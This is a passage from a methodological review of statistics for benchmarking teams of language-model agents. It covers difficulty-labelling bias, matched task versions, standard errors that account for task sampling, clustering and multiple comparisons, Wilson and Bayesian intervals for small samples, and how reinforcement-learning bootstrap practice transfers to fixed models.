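If tasks are labelled "Hard" because models failed them, a low success rate on those tasks is not a finding. Chance alone can produce a difference between levels. Suppose five models each attempt 100 equally difficult tasks once, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. About 19 tasks will have one success or none, and if the designer labels these "Hard", the success rate at that level will be about 17%. About 19 others will have four or five successes, and if these are labelled "Easy", the rate will be about 83%. New attempts would succeed half the time at both levels.

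The remedy is to grade the tasks with one set of models and test a different set. The second set's results then don't affect the labels, and in the imaginary example its success rate would be about 50% at both levels. Ge and colleagues apply this principle to single coding agents, each made up of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. In one test, they left out some of the agents, used the rest to estimate the difficulty of the tasks and the abilities of the models and scaffolds, and then predicted the omitted agents' results.

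Successful predictions of this kind don't prove that the tasks are in the right order. A common measure of such predictions is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Krsteski and Meyer assigned the same difficulty to every task and still reached 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Using the fitted difficulties raised this to 0.937. A test of the grading should therefore check the task order directly, for example by fitting b separately on two groups of models and comparing the resulting orders.

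Khatua and colleagues partly take this approach. They grade tasks by how well models do alone, then test the same models in pairs. Pairs fall furthest behind single agents at middle difficulty, and the way tasks are labelled doesn't guarantee this result. Lucky solo successes make some tasks look easier than they are, which should exaggerate the gap on easy tasks, yet the gap there was small. A small gap on hard tasks is less informative, because single agents rarely succeed and pairs can't do much worse.

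New models don't help if the task itself is faulty. Krsteski and Meyer warn that fitted difficulty can also reflect impossible tasks, overly strict scoring or a model's familiarity with the material. Designers can check for the first two. Chen and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each of their 48 tasks and confirmed that every solution passed. On twelve of the tasks, they also confirmed that the scoring rejected 36 deliberately damaged results and accepted 24 valid alternatives or repairs. Familiarity is harder to rule out because few companies disclose their training data.

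### Harder tasks differ in many ways at once

Even a reliable ranking of tasks by difficulty doesn't show why the hard ones are hard. On a subset of AgentWorld's tasks, Shu and colleagues withheld the documents that explain recipes and locations, and Gemini's success rate fell from 54.3% to 29.4%. Cutting the limit from 50 rounds to 10 instead reduced it to 37.1%. A task could therefore be graded as hard because of poor documentation or a tight round limit, even if the cooperation it requires is no more demanding than in other tasks.

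MAMUBench has the same problem with team size. In the budget scenarios, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that took any action dropped from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. But the larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so team size may not explain the whole drop.

Designers can respond by writing matched versions of a realistic task. Paliskara and colleagues did this for the clinic. They took 12 medical problems and wrote two versions of each. In one, the patient gives all the facts that show the urgency in a single call, and in the other, the facts arrive over two to five calls. The team, with one agent per caller, succeeds if it books the urgent patient in time and finds a new appointment for the patient it displaces. The table shows success rates:

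| Model | Team, facts together | Team, facts scattered | Coordinator, facts together | Coordinator, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.8% | 88.7% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 56.9% | 96.8% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6% | 44.9% | 89.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 67.9% | 92.1% | 76.3% |

When the facts were scattered, the GPT-5.6-sol team lost 36 points and its coordinator lost only 4, so for this model most of the added difficulty came from having separate agents. Sonnet 5's coordinator lost 29 points, so the scattered version is also much harder for a single agent. Opus 5 was hardly affected in either role. Many of its teams' failures came instead from its agents' tendency to book urgent patients on a later day rather than move a routine appointment. An instruction to insist on a same-day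 visit, combined with other advice, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all 24 scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%.

Matched versions give a realistic benchmark some of the control of a generated one, though only for the differences the designer chose to write.

### Few tasks at each level

Written tasks take a lot of work to produce, so dividing them into levels soon leaves very few in each. Chen and colleagues used eight tasks in each of six subject categories and ran each system once per task. A single success changes a category score by 12.5 percentage points, and a score of 0 out of 8 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 32% by the Wilson method. No system solved more than three of the 48 tasks. With one underlying model, a single agent solved three and the best team two, and with the other model the results were reversed.

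AgentWorld's category results are less reliable than they look. Shu and colleagues report an average success rate of 12% on tasks classed as "coordination", with individual models ranging from 0 to 50%. Four models attempting the same two tasks once each would produce these figures if only one of the eight attempts succeeded.

One reply is to give each task a difficulty value and fit a single curve of success against difficulty, instead of dividing the tasks. Every task then contributes to the whole curve. This works only if the assumed shape of the curve is roughly right, and the curve is still uncertain at difficulties with few tasks.

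Another is to get more tasks out of the same material. Khatua and colleagues wrote groups of features that can all be added to the same version of a library, and made a task from every pair in a group. A group of six features gives 15 tasks, and their 34 groups gave 652. Tasks from the same group share code and features, however, so the 652 tasks carry less information than 652 unrelated ones would. The cost of running the agents also limits designers. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens in one pass through MAMUBench's 74 scenarios, or 46 million per scenario.

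## The case for calculating standard errors over tasks

An evaluator can get many episodes from a few tasks by running each task several times. Twenty mazes with five conversations each give 100 scores, as do 100 mazes with one conversation each, but some evaluators argue that the two designs are not equally precise. Readers usually take a score to describe how a team handles a kind of task, and the first design covers only 20 examples of that kind. On this view, the standard error should include the uncertainty from which tasks the evaluator happened to draw.

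### Tasks as a sample from a population

Much later work builds on Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinitely large "super-population" of similar questions. The quantity of interest is the mean score over that whole population, and the benchmark score is only an estimate of it. For a maze generator, the population is all the 6 by 6 mazes that the program could produce.

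*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of why rerunning the same questions can't reveal the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each model always gives the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The spread between repeat runs is zero, but a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better.

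### A formula with two parts

Most teams do vary from run to run, so the standard error has to combine two kinds of luck. Let p be the chance that a team solves a particular maze. A single conversation about that maze scores 1 or 0, with variance p(1 − p), and the average of K separate conversations has variance p(1 − p)/K. But p itself differs from maze to maze, and the evaluator doesn't choose which mazes the generator produces. The total variance of one maze's average score is the variance of p between mazes plus the average of p(1 − p)/K. Averaging over n independently drawn mazes divides this total by n:

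variance of the mean score = (variance of p between mazes + average of p(1 − p)/K) / n

The standard error is the square root. More mazes shrink both parts, while more conversations per maze shrink only the second.

Suppose the team's chance of success, p, is 0.82 on half of all mazes and 0.18 on the other half. Its mean success rate is 0.5. Each p is about 0.32 from the mean, so the variance between mazes is 0.10, and p(1 − p) is about 0.15 for both halves.

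| Design | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mazes, 1 conversation each | (0.10 + 0.15)/20 | 0.112 |
| 20 mazes, 5 conversations each | (0.10 + 0.15/5)/20 | 0.081 |
| 20 mazes, unlimited conversations | 0.10/20 | 0.071 |
| 100 mazes, 1 conversation each | (0.10 + 0.15)/100 | 0.050 |

An evaluator who runs 20 mazes five times each and treats the results as 100 independent episodes will calculate a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.050. This is correct for 100 different mazes, but for these 20 it should be 0.081. The 95% interval would extend 10 percentage points to either side when it should extend 16. Miller warns against this pooling because several answers to one question are not independent.

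With one conversation per maze, the simple formula is correct however much the mazes differ. The two parts then add up to 0.25, the mean times one minus the mean, however that total is split between them. The standard error of 0.10 calculated earlier for 14 successes on 20 different mazes therefore needs no correction.

Evaluators can apply the method without knowing p by averaging the scores for each maze and treating the n averages as the data. Suppose the 14 successes came instead from four conversations about each of five mazes, with 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 successes. The five averages are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Their standard deviation, calculated with n − 1 = 4 in the denominator, is 0.326, and the standard error is 0.326/√5 ≈ 0.146. Someone who wants to describe mazes in general should treat these results as five observations rather than 20.

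### How different are the tasks in practice?

Pooling understates the variance of the mean more when repeat runs of the same task give similar results. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho), measures this similarity as the between-task variance divided by the total variance. In the maze example it is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. Pooling understates the variance of the mean by a factor called the *design effect*, 1 + (K − 1)ρ, which is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 here. The 100 conversations therefore give about as much information as 100/2.6 ≈ 38 independent ones.

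Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts for single models writing code. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, under two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median ρ was 0.74, so repeat runs added little information about other problems. Pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been. Intervals that accounted for the repeats could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

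Wang, by contrast, compared two models on the same questions and found that at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, randomness in the answers usually contributed more uncertainty than the choice of questions. The two findings are compatible, because subtracting one model's score from another's on each question removes much of the difference in difficulty but leaves the randomness of both models. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of only 0.3, which makes answers more consistent. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about the behaviour of short programs, Wang found that the choice of questions contributed more at temperature 0.2, while randomness in the answers contributed more at 0.8.

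Neither result transfers directly to teams. Chance can change the outcome at more points in a long conversation between agents, which could make ρ lower than for a single piece of code, and Zhou and colleagues exclude multi-turn settings from their conclusions. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the split from the team's own results. The variance of the maze averages overstates the true variance between mazes, because a few conversations give only a rough estimate of each p. To correct for this, Zhou and colleagues estimate the within-maze part as the average of p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), using the observed rates, and subtract 1/K of it from the variance of the averages. For the five mazes above, the within-maze part is 0.167 and the between-maze part is 0.106 − 0.167/4 ≈ 0.065. Five mazes are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the procedure is the same for 50.

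Two sets of questions can have the same mean score but different sources of variation. *New Report*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a group of models that scores about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. On questions about tables of penguins, results for each question tend to be consistent, but some questions are much harder than others. The questions about logical fallacies are more alike in difficulty, but the answers to each one are less consistent, so repeat runs would be more useful there.

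Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can instead increase the standard error. Miller points out that it may only move variance from the conversations to the tasks, where averaging over repeat runs can't remove it. In an extreme version of the maze example, a team without any randomness would always solve the mazes on which it had an 82% chance and never solve the others. The variance between mazes would rise from 0.10 to 0.25. With 20 mazes and five conversations each, the standard error would be 0.112 instead of 0.081, even though repeat runs would agree perfectly.

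### The score of these tasks or of tasks like them

Not every evaluator needs a standard error over tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, the expected score on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, the expected score on all similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the between-task part of the variance disappears, so the 20 mazes with five conversations each would have a standard error of √(0.15/100) ≈ 0.039. The pooled figure of 0.050 is therefore too large for these 20 mazes, though too small for mazes in general. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it needed to be for the fixed set.

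Several recent benchmarks report only the uncertainty from repeat runs. *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific research, gives one system's overall score as 0.5053 ± 0.0058, with the tasks held fixed. Readers could easily mistake this small uncertainty for precision about research tasks in general. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by labelling its figures "rerun standard errors" and stating that its intervals refer to repeated execution of a fixed evaluation.

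Wang accepts a fixed set of questions as the target when those questions matter in themselves, as in a driving theory test with published questions or a list of important open problems. A difficulty sweep rarely fits that description, because someone who reports that teams do worse on 8 by 8 mazes than on 6 by 6 mazes wants that to hold for mazes nobody has generated yet.

### Tasks that come in groups

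Sometimes the tasks themselves are not independent draws. A reading test may ask 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get many of them wrong. A *clustered standard error* treats the passage as the unit that was drawn. Miller's formula adds a correction to the ordinary calculation for N scores:

clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + S/N²)

S is a sum over every pair of different scores in the same cluster, with each pair counted in both orders. Each pair contributes the product of the two scores' differences from the overall mean. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, S is positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, S is close to zero.

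Repeat conversations about one maze also form a cluster. In the example with five mazes and 14 successes, the ordinary standard error is 0.105 (dividing by 19) and S is 2.6, so the clustered standard error is √(0.105² + 2.6/400) ≈ 0.132. This is below the 0.146 calculated from the five averages because the formula tends to underestimate the standard error when there are few clusters.

The correction can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading benchmark. Rewording a question doesn't produce an independent task either. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six versions of each question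 and treated the question as the unit. The design effects in six comparisons ranged from 0.9 to 3.0, so the rewordings were nearly as useful as new questions in some cases and much less useful in others.

Realistic team benchmarks often contain such groups. CooperBench's 652 tasks come from 34 sets of features, an average of 19 per set. If the sets were of equal size and the intraclass correlation were only 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 18 × 0.1 = 2.8, and the 652 tasks would provide about as much information as 230 independent ones. When groups are nested, such as conversations within tasks and tasks within libraries, the evaluator should cluster by the widest group, here the library. Otherwise the standard error will not account for the correlation between tasks from the same library.

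### Comparing more than two teams

Miller's method compares two models at a time, while a benchmark table may list a dozen. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends it to any number. Testing every pair separately makes false positives more likely, because each test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. In simulations with four equally good models, which form six pairs, at least one of the six tests gave a false positive 19% of the time.

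Mandujano Reyes recommends running one overall test of whether the models differ, then comparing pairs under a stricter threshold. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of pairs. For six small open models tested on 1,497 questions, it lowered the threshold to 0.05/15 ≈ 0.0033, and only three of the five apparent differences met it. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied a similar correction to published scores for nine models on a test of more than 14,000 questions, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were still not statistically significant.

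ALEM's main table has 13 models, which form 78 pairs at each difficulty level. If all 13 were equally good, testing every pair at a 5% significance threshold without correction would produce an average of 78 × 0.05 ≈ 4 false differences per difficulty level. A researcher who planned a single comparison in advance doesn't need to correct for the other 77, but someone who searches the table for the most striking gap does.

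### When twenty tasks are too few for the textbook interval

Miller uses the textbook 95% interval, which relies on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent scores follows a bell-shaped curve almost regardless of how the individual scores are distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that specialised benchmarks often have too few tasks for this to hold.

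The failure is clearest when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. A score of 0 in 20, like the earlier score of 20 in 20, gives an interval of zero width, although a team with a true success rate of 10% would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. A score of 19 in 20 gives an interval from 85% to 105%.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested less extreme cases by simulation. They drew success rates at random, generated test results from them and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

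One remedy they recommend is the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The textbook method calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so when that rate is 0, it wrongly gives an interval of zero width. Wilson's method instead calculates the standard error from each possible true rate p, and the interval includes every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. For 0 successes in 20, the highest rate in the interval satisfies p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20). Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p = 0.192 × (1 − p), so p = 0.192/1.192 = 0.161. The interval runs from 0% to 16.1%.

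The general formula, with r for the observed success rate, n for the number of tasks and z = 1.96, is

centre = (r + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)

The centre lies closer to 50% than the observed rate does, and the interval never extends below 0% or above 100%.

A simple Bayesian interval gives nearly the same results. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each success rate is before the experiment, and updates it with the data. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, then after s successes and f failures the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), a standard distribution in statistics software. The range between its 2.5% and 97.5% points is a 95% *credible interval*. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside it. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary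 confidence interval this way.

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.0–0.0% | 0.0–16.1% | 0.1–16.1% |
| 14 of 20 | 49.9–90.1% | 48.1–85.5% | 47.8–85.4% |
| 70 of 100 | 61.0–79.0% | 60.4–78.1% | 60.4–78.1% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 67.2–72.8% | 67.1–72.8% | 67.1–72.8% |

The three methods agree once there are many successes and many failures, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They don't give a minimum size because it depends on the case. The alternatives require almost no computation and do no worse in large samples, so there is little reason to use the textbook interval for success rates in cells of 20 episodes.

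### Small samples with repeat runs

The Wilson interval assumes independent scores, as Chandrahas notes, so an evaluator with five conversations about each of 20 mazes can't enter 100 as the sample size. A rough fix from survey statistics is to enter the equivalent number of independent conversations, which was 38 in the earlier example. If the team fails in all 100 conversations, however, the results contain no information about ρ, and the cautious choice is to enter 20, which again gives an upper limit of 16.1%.

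Clustered standard errors also need many clusters to be reliable. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, intervals based on them contained the true rate too rarely when data were scarce. Only a two-layer Bayesian model performed well at every sample size. It assumes that each group's success rate comes from a Beta distribution around the overall rate, and it estimates both the overall rate and the spread between groups. The comparison favoured this method because the simulated data came from the model it assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with data that did not match the assumed prior, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the textbook ones.

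Related methods cover other kinds of team benchmark. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a two-layer model for evaluations limited to a few runs per task. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives Bayesian intervals for repeated answers that can each receive one of several grades, which would suit a benchmark that awards partial credit in fixed steps.

Little can be learned from a handful of tasks, whatever the method. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations. That rule would exclude every category of MAC-Bench, because each has eight tasks.

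### What a standard error over tasks leaves out

Even a correct standard error over tasks covers only the sources of variation that the experiment sampled. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows how much this can omit. When language models grade the answers, the score also depends on which model grades them and how the evaluator words the prompt. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard error was 53 to 70% smaller than one that included such choices. The corrected figure was therefore between 2.1 and 3.3 times as large. (Kaplan cites the reduction as 40 to 60%, which differs from the current version of Messing's paper.)

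These percentages don't apply to every benchmark. In the safety application, differences between the grading models accounted for 44% of the variance of the mean score, but a maze benchmark that checks routes with a program has no grading models. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, the questions accounted for about 80% and the wording of the prompt for less than 3%.

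Evidence from agent benchmarks is more relevant to team benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests single agents on 89 command-line tasks, and its published intervals reflect only repeat runs of those tasks. These intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When Messing recalculated them to include uncertainty from the choice of tasks and scaffold, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. Scores varied with how well each model suited a given scaffold, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

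Adding more tasks can't remove this kind of error. Suppose that equally reasonable wordings of the maze instructions would change a team's success rate with a standard deviation of 0.05. An evaluator who uses one wording has to add 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance, however many mazes the team attempts. With 500 mazes and one conversation each, the standard error over tasks is √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.022, which applies only to the wording used. The standard error for mazes and wordings together is √(0.0005 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.055. Messing showed this effect using language models in place of the human voters of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare pairs of replies. With a single grader and prompt, 95% intervals worked reasonably well for 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 comparisons they contained the average over all graders and prompts only 78% of the time.

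Instructions may matter more for teams than they do on a multiple-choice test. The philosophers' puzzle suggests this, because a paragraph of instructions ended Gemini's deadlocks, although that paragraph gave the agents new advice and didn't just change the wording.

The choice of partner creates the same problem. If model A plays every episode with the same model, the experiment has sampled only one partner, and the score describes only that pair, however many mazes they play. An evaluator who wants to measure how model A works with partners in general has to vary the partner and include the variance between partners, divided by the number of partners tested, when calculating the standard error.

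The standard error also depends on the population from which the tasks came. A maze generator with random seeds draws at random from a defined set, but people who write tasks by hand do not, and nobody can list the other tasks they might have written. Zhou and colleagues concede that their LeetCode problems were simply the most recent ones, which makes the wider population an idealisation. The interval is then reliable only if future tasks resemble the present ones. AgentWorld shows how far results can shift when they don't, as Gemini's success rate fell by more than five times its standard error between the original tasks and their variants.

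## The case for treating each seeded run as one observation

The intervals in ALEM's main table come from a different tradition, reinforcement learning, where researchers repeat a whole experiment under several seeds, reduce each repetition to one score, and calculate the uncertainty from the spread of those scores. They developed this practice for agents that learn by trial and error. A language model in a benchmark has already finished its training, so the same calculation can mean something else.

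### Why reinforcement learning counts training runs

In reinforcement learning, the seed sets the starting values of the agent's neural network and the random actions it tries early on. The agent learns from the results of those actions, so the same program can produce a good agent under one seed and a useless one under another. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. When they used PPO, a common algorithm, to train agents to swing up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed.

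Running more test episodes doesn't remove the variation between training seeds. Suppose researchers train ten teams under ten seeds and test each team in 320 episodes. If the ten win rates have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the mean is 0.15/√10 ≈ 0.047. Treating all 3,200 episodes as independent would give √(0.21/3,200) ≈ 0.008, which is nearly six times too small.

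Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) objected in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that most papers compared average scores without accounting for the number of training runs, which had fallen as benchmarks required more computation. They recommended bootstrap intervals and released a library, rliable, to calculate them. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) adapted this advice to teams of learning agents in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. A third of the 75 papers they surveyed on such teams gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Their protocol asks for ten training runs per algorithm, with each run contributing one number per task. It uses 32 test episodes at regular points during training and 320 for the final score.

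Tessera and colleagues use the same library for ALEM, with 20 seeds per difficulty level for open-weight models and 10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. On Hard, Gemini's coordination score is 17.5% of the available reward, with an interval from 13.5 to 21.5. The interval's half-width of 4 points implies a standard error of about 4/1.96 ≈ 2.0 points and a standard deviation between episodes of about 2.0 × √10 ≈ 6.5 points. Single episodes therefore vary much more than the interval might suggest. Tanaka and Mahmood warn against reading such intervals as a measure of spread, and propose also reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. However, ten episodes are too few to estimate that range.

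### The stratified bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap appeals to these researchers because it makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. In Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, only about a third of the score distributions were compatible with a bell curve. The *stratified* version keeps the tasks separate while it resamples. Suppose a team scores 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 in five runs of an easy task and 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 in five runs of a hard one. The means are 60 and 14, and the overall score is 37. The computer then works as follows:

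1. It draws five scores at random from the easy task, allowing repeats. It might draw 55, 70, 70, 50 and 60, with a mean of 61.
2. It does the same for the hard task, and might draw 12, 12, 18, 14 and 10, with a mean of 13.2.
3. It averages the two means, which gives 37.1.
4. It repeats these steps thousands of times, sorts the results and reports the range that holds the middle 95%.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the resampled averages, 1.7. If the computer drew each sample of ten from all ten scores without separating them by task, some samples would contain seven easy runs and three hard ones, and the standard error would be 7.5. Stratifying prevents this by giving every sample the same mix of tasks as the experiment. Because the tasks are held fixed, the interval applies only to these two tasks. Agarwal and colleagues point out that resampling the tasks themselves would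 measure something different.

ALEM's table gives a separate interval for each difficulty level. If each level counts as one task, there is nothing to stratify, and the method becomes the ordinary bootstrap. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five to ten runs per task can be enough when the score averages over many tasks, but a single task needs at least 20 to 30. The seed counts for ALEM's open-weight models are at the lower end of that range, and those for the two commercial models are below it. The hand-written program used as a reference policy had five seeds.

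With few seeds, the bootstrap interval is too narrow compared with Student's t, the standard small-sample interval for bell-shaped scores. The bootstrap divides by n instead of n − 1 when it measures the spread, and it ignores the uncertainty in estimating the spread from a few scores. Its interval is about 9% narrower with 20 seeds, 18% with 10 and 37% with 5.

Pass-or-fail scores cause further problems. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting. When the simulations compared two systems on the same pass-or-fail tasks, no version of the bootstrap produced intervals that contained the true difference as often as they should, even with 100 tasks. The paper advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 scores. For graded scores between 0 and 1, it recommends an interval calculated on the log-odds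 scale.

### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues also recommended replacing the mean with the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The scores 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 80 have a mean of 16, although seven of the eight are below that. Their interquartile mean is 7.5, the average of 6, 7, 8 and 9. Gorsane and colleagues adopted the interquartile mean because outliers can dominate the mean and the median varies more between experiments.

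The interquartile mean is misleading when each run is scored only as a success or a failure. A team that solves 14 of 20 mazes has a success rate of 0.70. Dropping its five lowest and five highest scores removes five failures and five successes. That leaves one failure and nine successes, so its interquartile mean is 0.90.

| Successes in 20 | Success rate | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
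| 15 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Between success rates of 0.25 and 0.75, the interquartile mean equals twice the success rate minus 0.5, so differences between success rates double. Below that range it is always 0 and above it always 1, so differences disappear. A team whose success rate falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.05 as the mazes grow would appear perfect at first, then drop sharply, then stay at zero. Anyone looking for the difficulty at which teamwork breaks down could mistake this for a sudden threshold.

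The statistic causes less trouble in reinforcement learning because each score is usually an average over many episodes. A team that wins 224 of 320 test episodes scores 0.70, which enters the calculation as one number between 0 and 1. Trimming can still hide failed training. If 30% of the runs fail, as in the pendulum task, failures make up only 10% of the runs left after trimming. Tessera and colleagues avoid the problem in ALEM by reporting ordinary means of graded scores.

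### Twenty zeros

ALEM's table shows another weakness of the bootstrap. Llama 3.1 8B has a coordination score of 0.0% on both Easy and Medium, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0 each time. If all 20 scores are zero, every sample drawn from them is also all zeros, so the interval has no width. An interval with no width would be reasonable only if the model could never earn coordination reward.

The same model's score on Hard makes this doubtful. It was 0.3%, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.9, which a single successful episode out of 20 would produce. Drawing 20 episodes with replacement misses that episode 36% of the time and includes it at most three times 98% of the time, so the interval runs from zero to three times the mean.

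Suppose Llama earns some coordination reward in 5% of episodes at every level. The chance of seeing no reward in 20 episodes is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%, and when this happens, the bootstrap interval excludes the true value. With three levels, there is about a 25% chance that exactly one has a score above zero. The table is therefore no evidence that this model coordinates better on Hard than on Easy.

A more cautious analysis would first count the episodes that earned any coordination reward. For 0 out of 20 episodes, the Wilson interval extends to 16%. If a successful episode earns about 6% of the available reward, as a single successful episode on Hard would have, the true mean on Easy could be as high as about 1% (0.16 × 6%). This limit is rough because a successful episode might earn more than 6%.

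Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, proposes correcting the bootstrap by adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. For 20 failures, the interval is then 0% to about 14%. Anglin designed the method for measures of how well a program classifies texts, but it works for any pass-or-fail score. It suits ALEM's graded scores less well because an invented success would be an episode that earns the entire coordination reward, which no team comes close to doing.

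### What a seed changes when the model is fixed

The main objection to borrowing this practice is that the original reason for it doesn't apply to language models. In reinforcement learning, each seed produces a newly trained agent, but a language model's weights stay the same from one seed to the next. In ALEM, the seed changes the world, and the agents' replies vary through sampling. Twenty seeds therefore measure how one fixed model performs across worlds and conversations. They can't show whether Google would get an equally cooperative model if it trained Gemini again.

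This also changes what should count as one observation. In Gorsane and colleagues' protocol, the same trained team plays all 320 final episodes, so its strengths and weaknesses affect every one. Averaging the episodes into one score keeps the luck of that training run from being counted 320 times. Episodes with a fixed language model also share weights, but those weights are what is being tested, so there is no training luck to average out. Two episodes can still share a world, so the evaluator has to group episodes by world.

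### Why a whole episode still counts once

Defenders of the practice can reply that chance still has large effects after training because agents react to one another. If a small early difference can change the whole course of an episode, the episode is the smallest unit an evaluator can treat as independent.

There is good evidence for such effects. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeat runs of single coding agents token by token. For one model at the default temperature, runs first differed at a median of the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through. The difference could then spread to the agent's commands, their results and finally the outcome.

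*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) tests this in groups. Committees of five agents discussed three policy options for 20 rounds, and each agent stated its preferences in every round. On a system set up to be fully deterministic, exact reruns produced identical results. But when the researchers reworded the opening text without changing its meaning, the committees' average preferences drifted apart over the rounds, and the final decision sometimes changed. On commercial services, even reruns with the same text diverged at temperature 0.

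Larger groups can behave in a similar way. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) follows populations of agents in several parallel worlds, where recommendations build up as agents finish the task. Early on, a single recommendation can noticeably shift the options' shares. The worlds continued to differ from a population of agents choosing independently, though the gap developed differently across models and worlds.

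These results are a strong reason not to count anything smaller than an episode as an observation. A committee of five agents produces 100 statements of preference in 20 rounds, but they are all part of one discussion with one decision. An ALEM episode can last 10,000 steps, with three agents acting at each step, but it provides only one observation of how well the team does. An evaluator who treated steps or agents as independent would get a standard error that is far too small.

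Conversations in the same world still share its advantages and obstacles, so the argument doesn't show that every episode is an independent observation of the whole benchmark. Amplification makes repeat runs more useful, but they can't replace runs in new worlds.

### Where the two methods agree and where they differ

When every seed generates a new world and the team plays it once, the run-based and task-based methods treat the data the same way. Twenty seeds are then 20 tasks with one conversation each. With 14 successes, both methods give a standard error of about 0.10, and the bootstrap and textbook intervals both run from 0.50 to 0.90. ALEM is designed this way, so its intervals account for variation between worlds as well as between conversations, although the problems with small samples and zeros remain.

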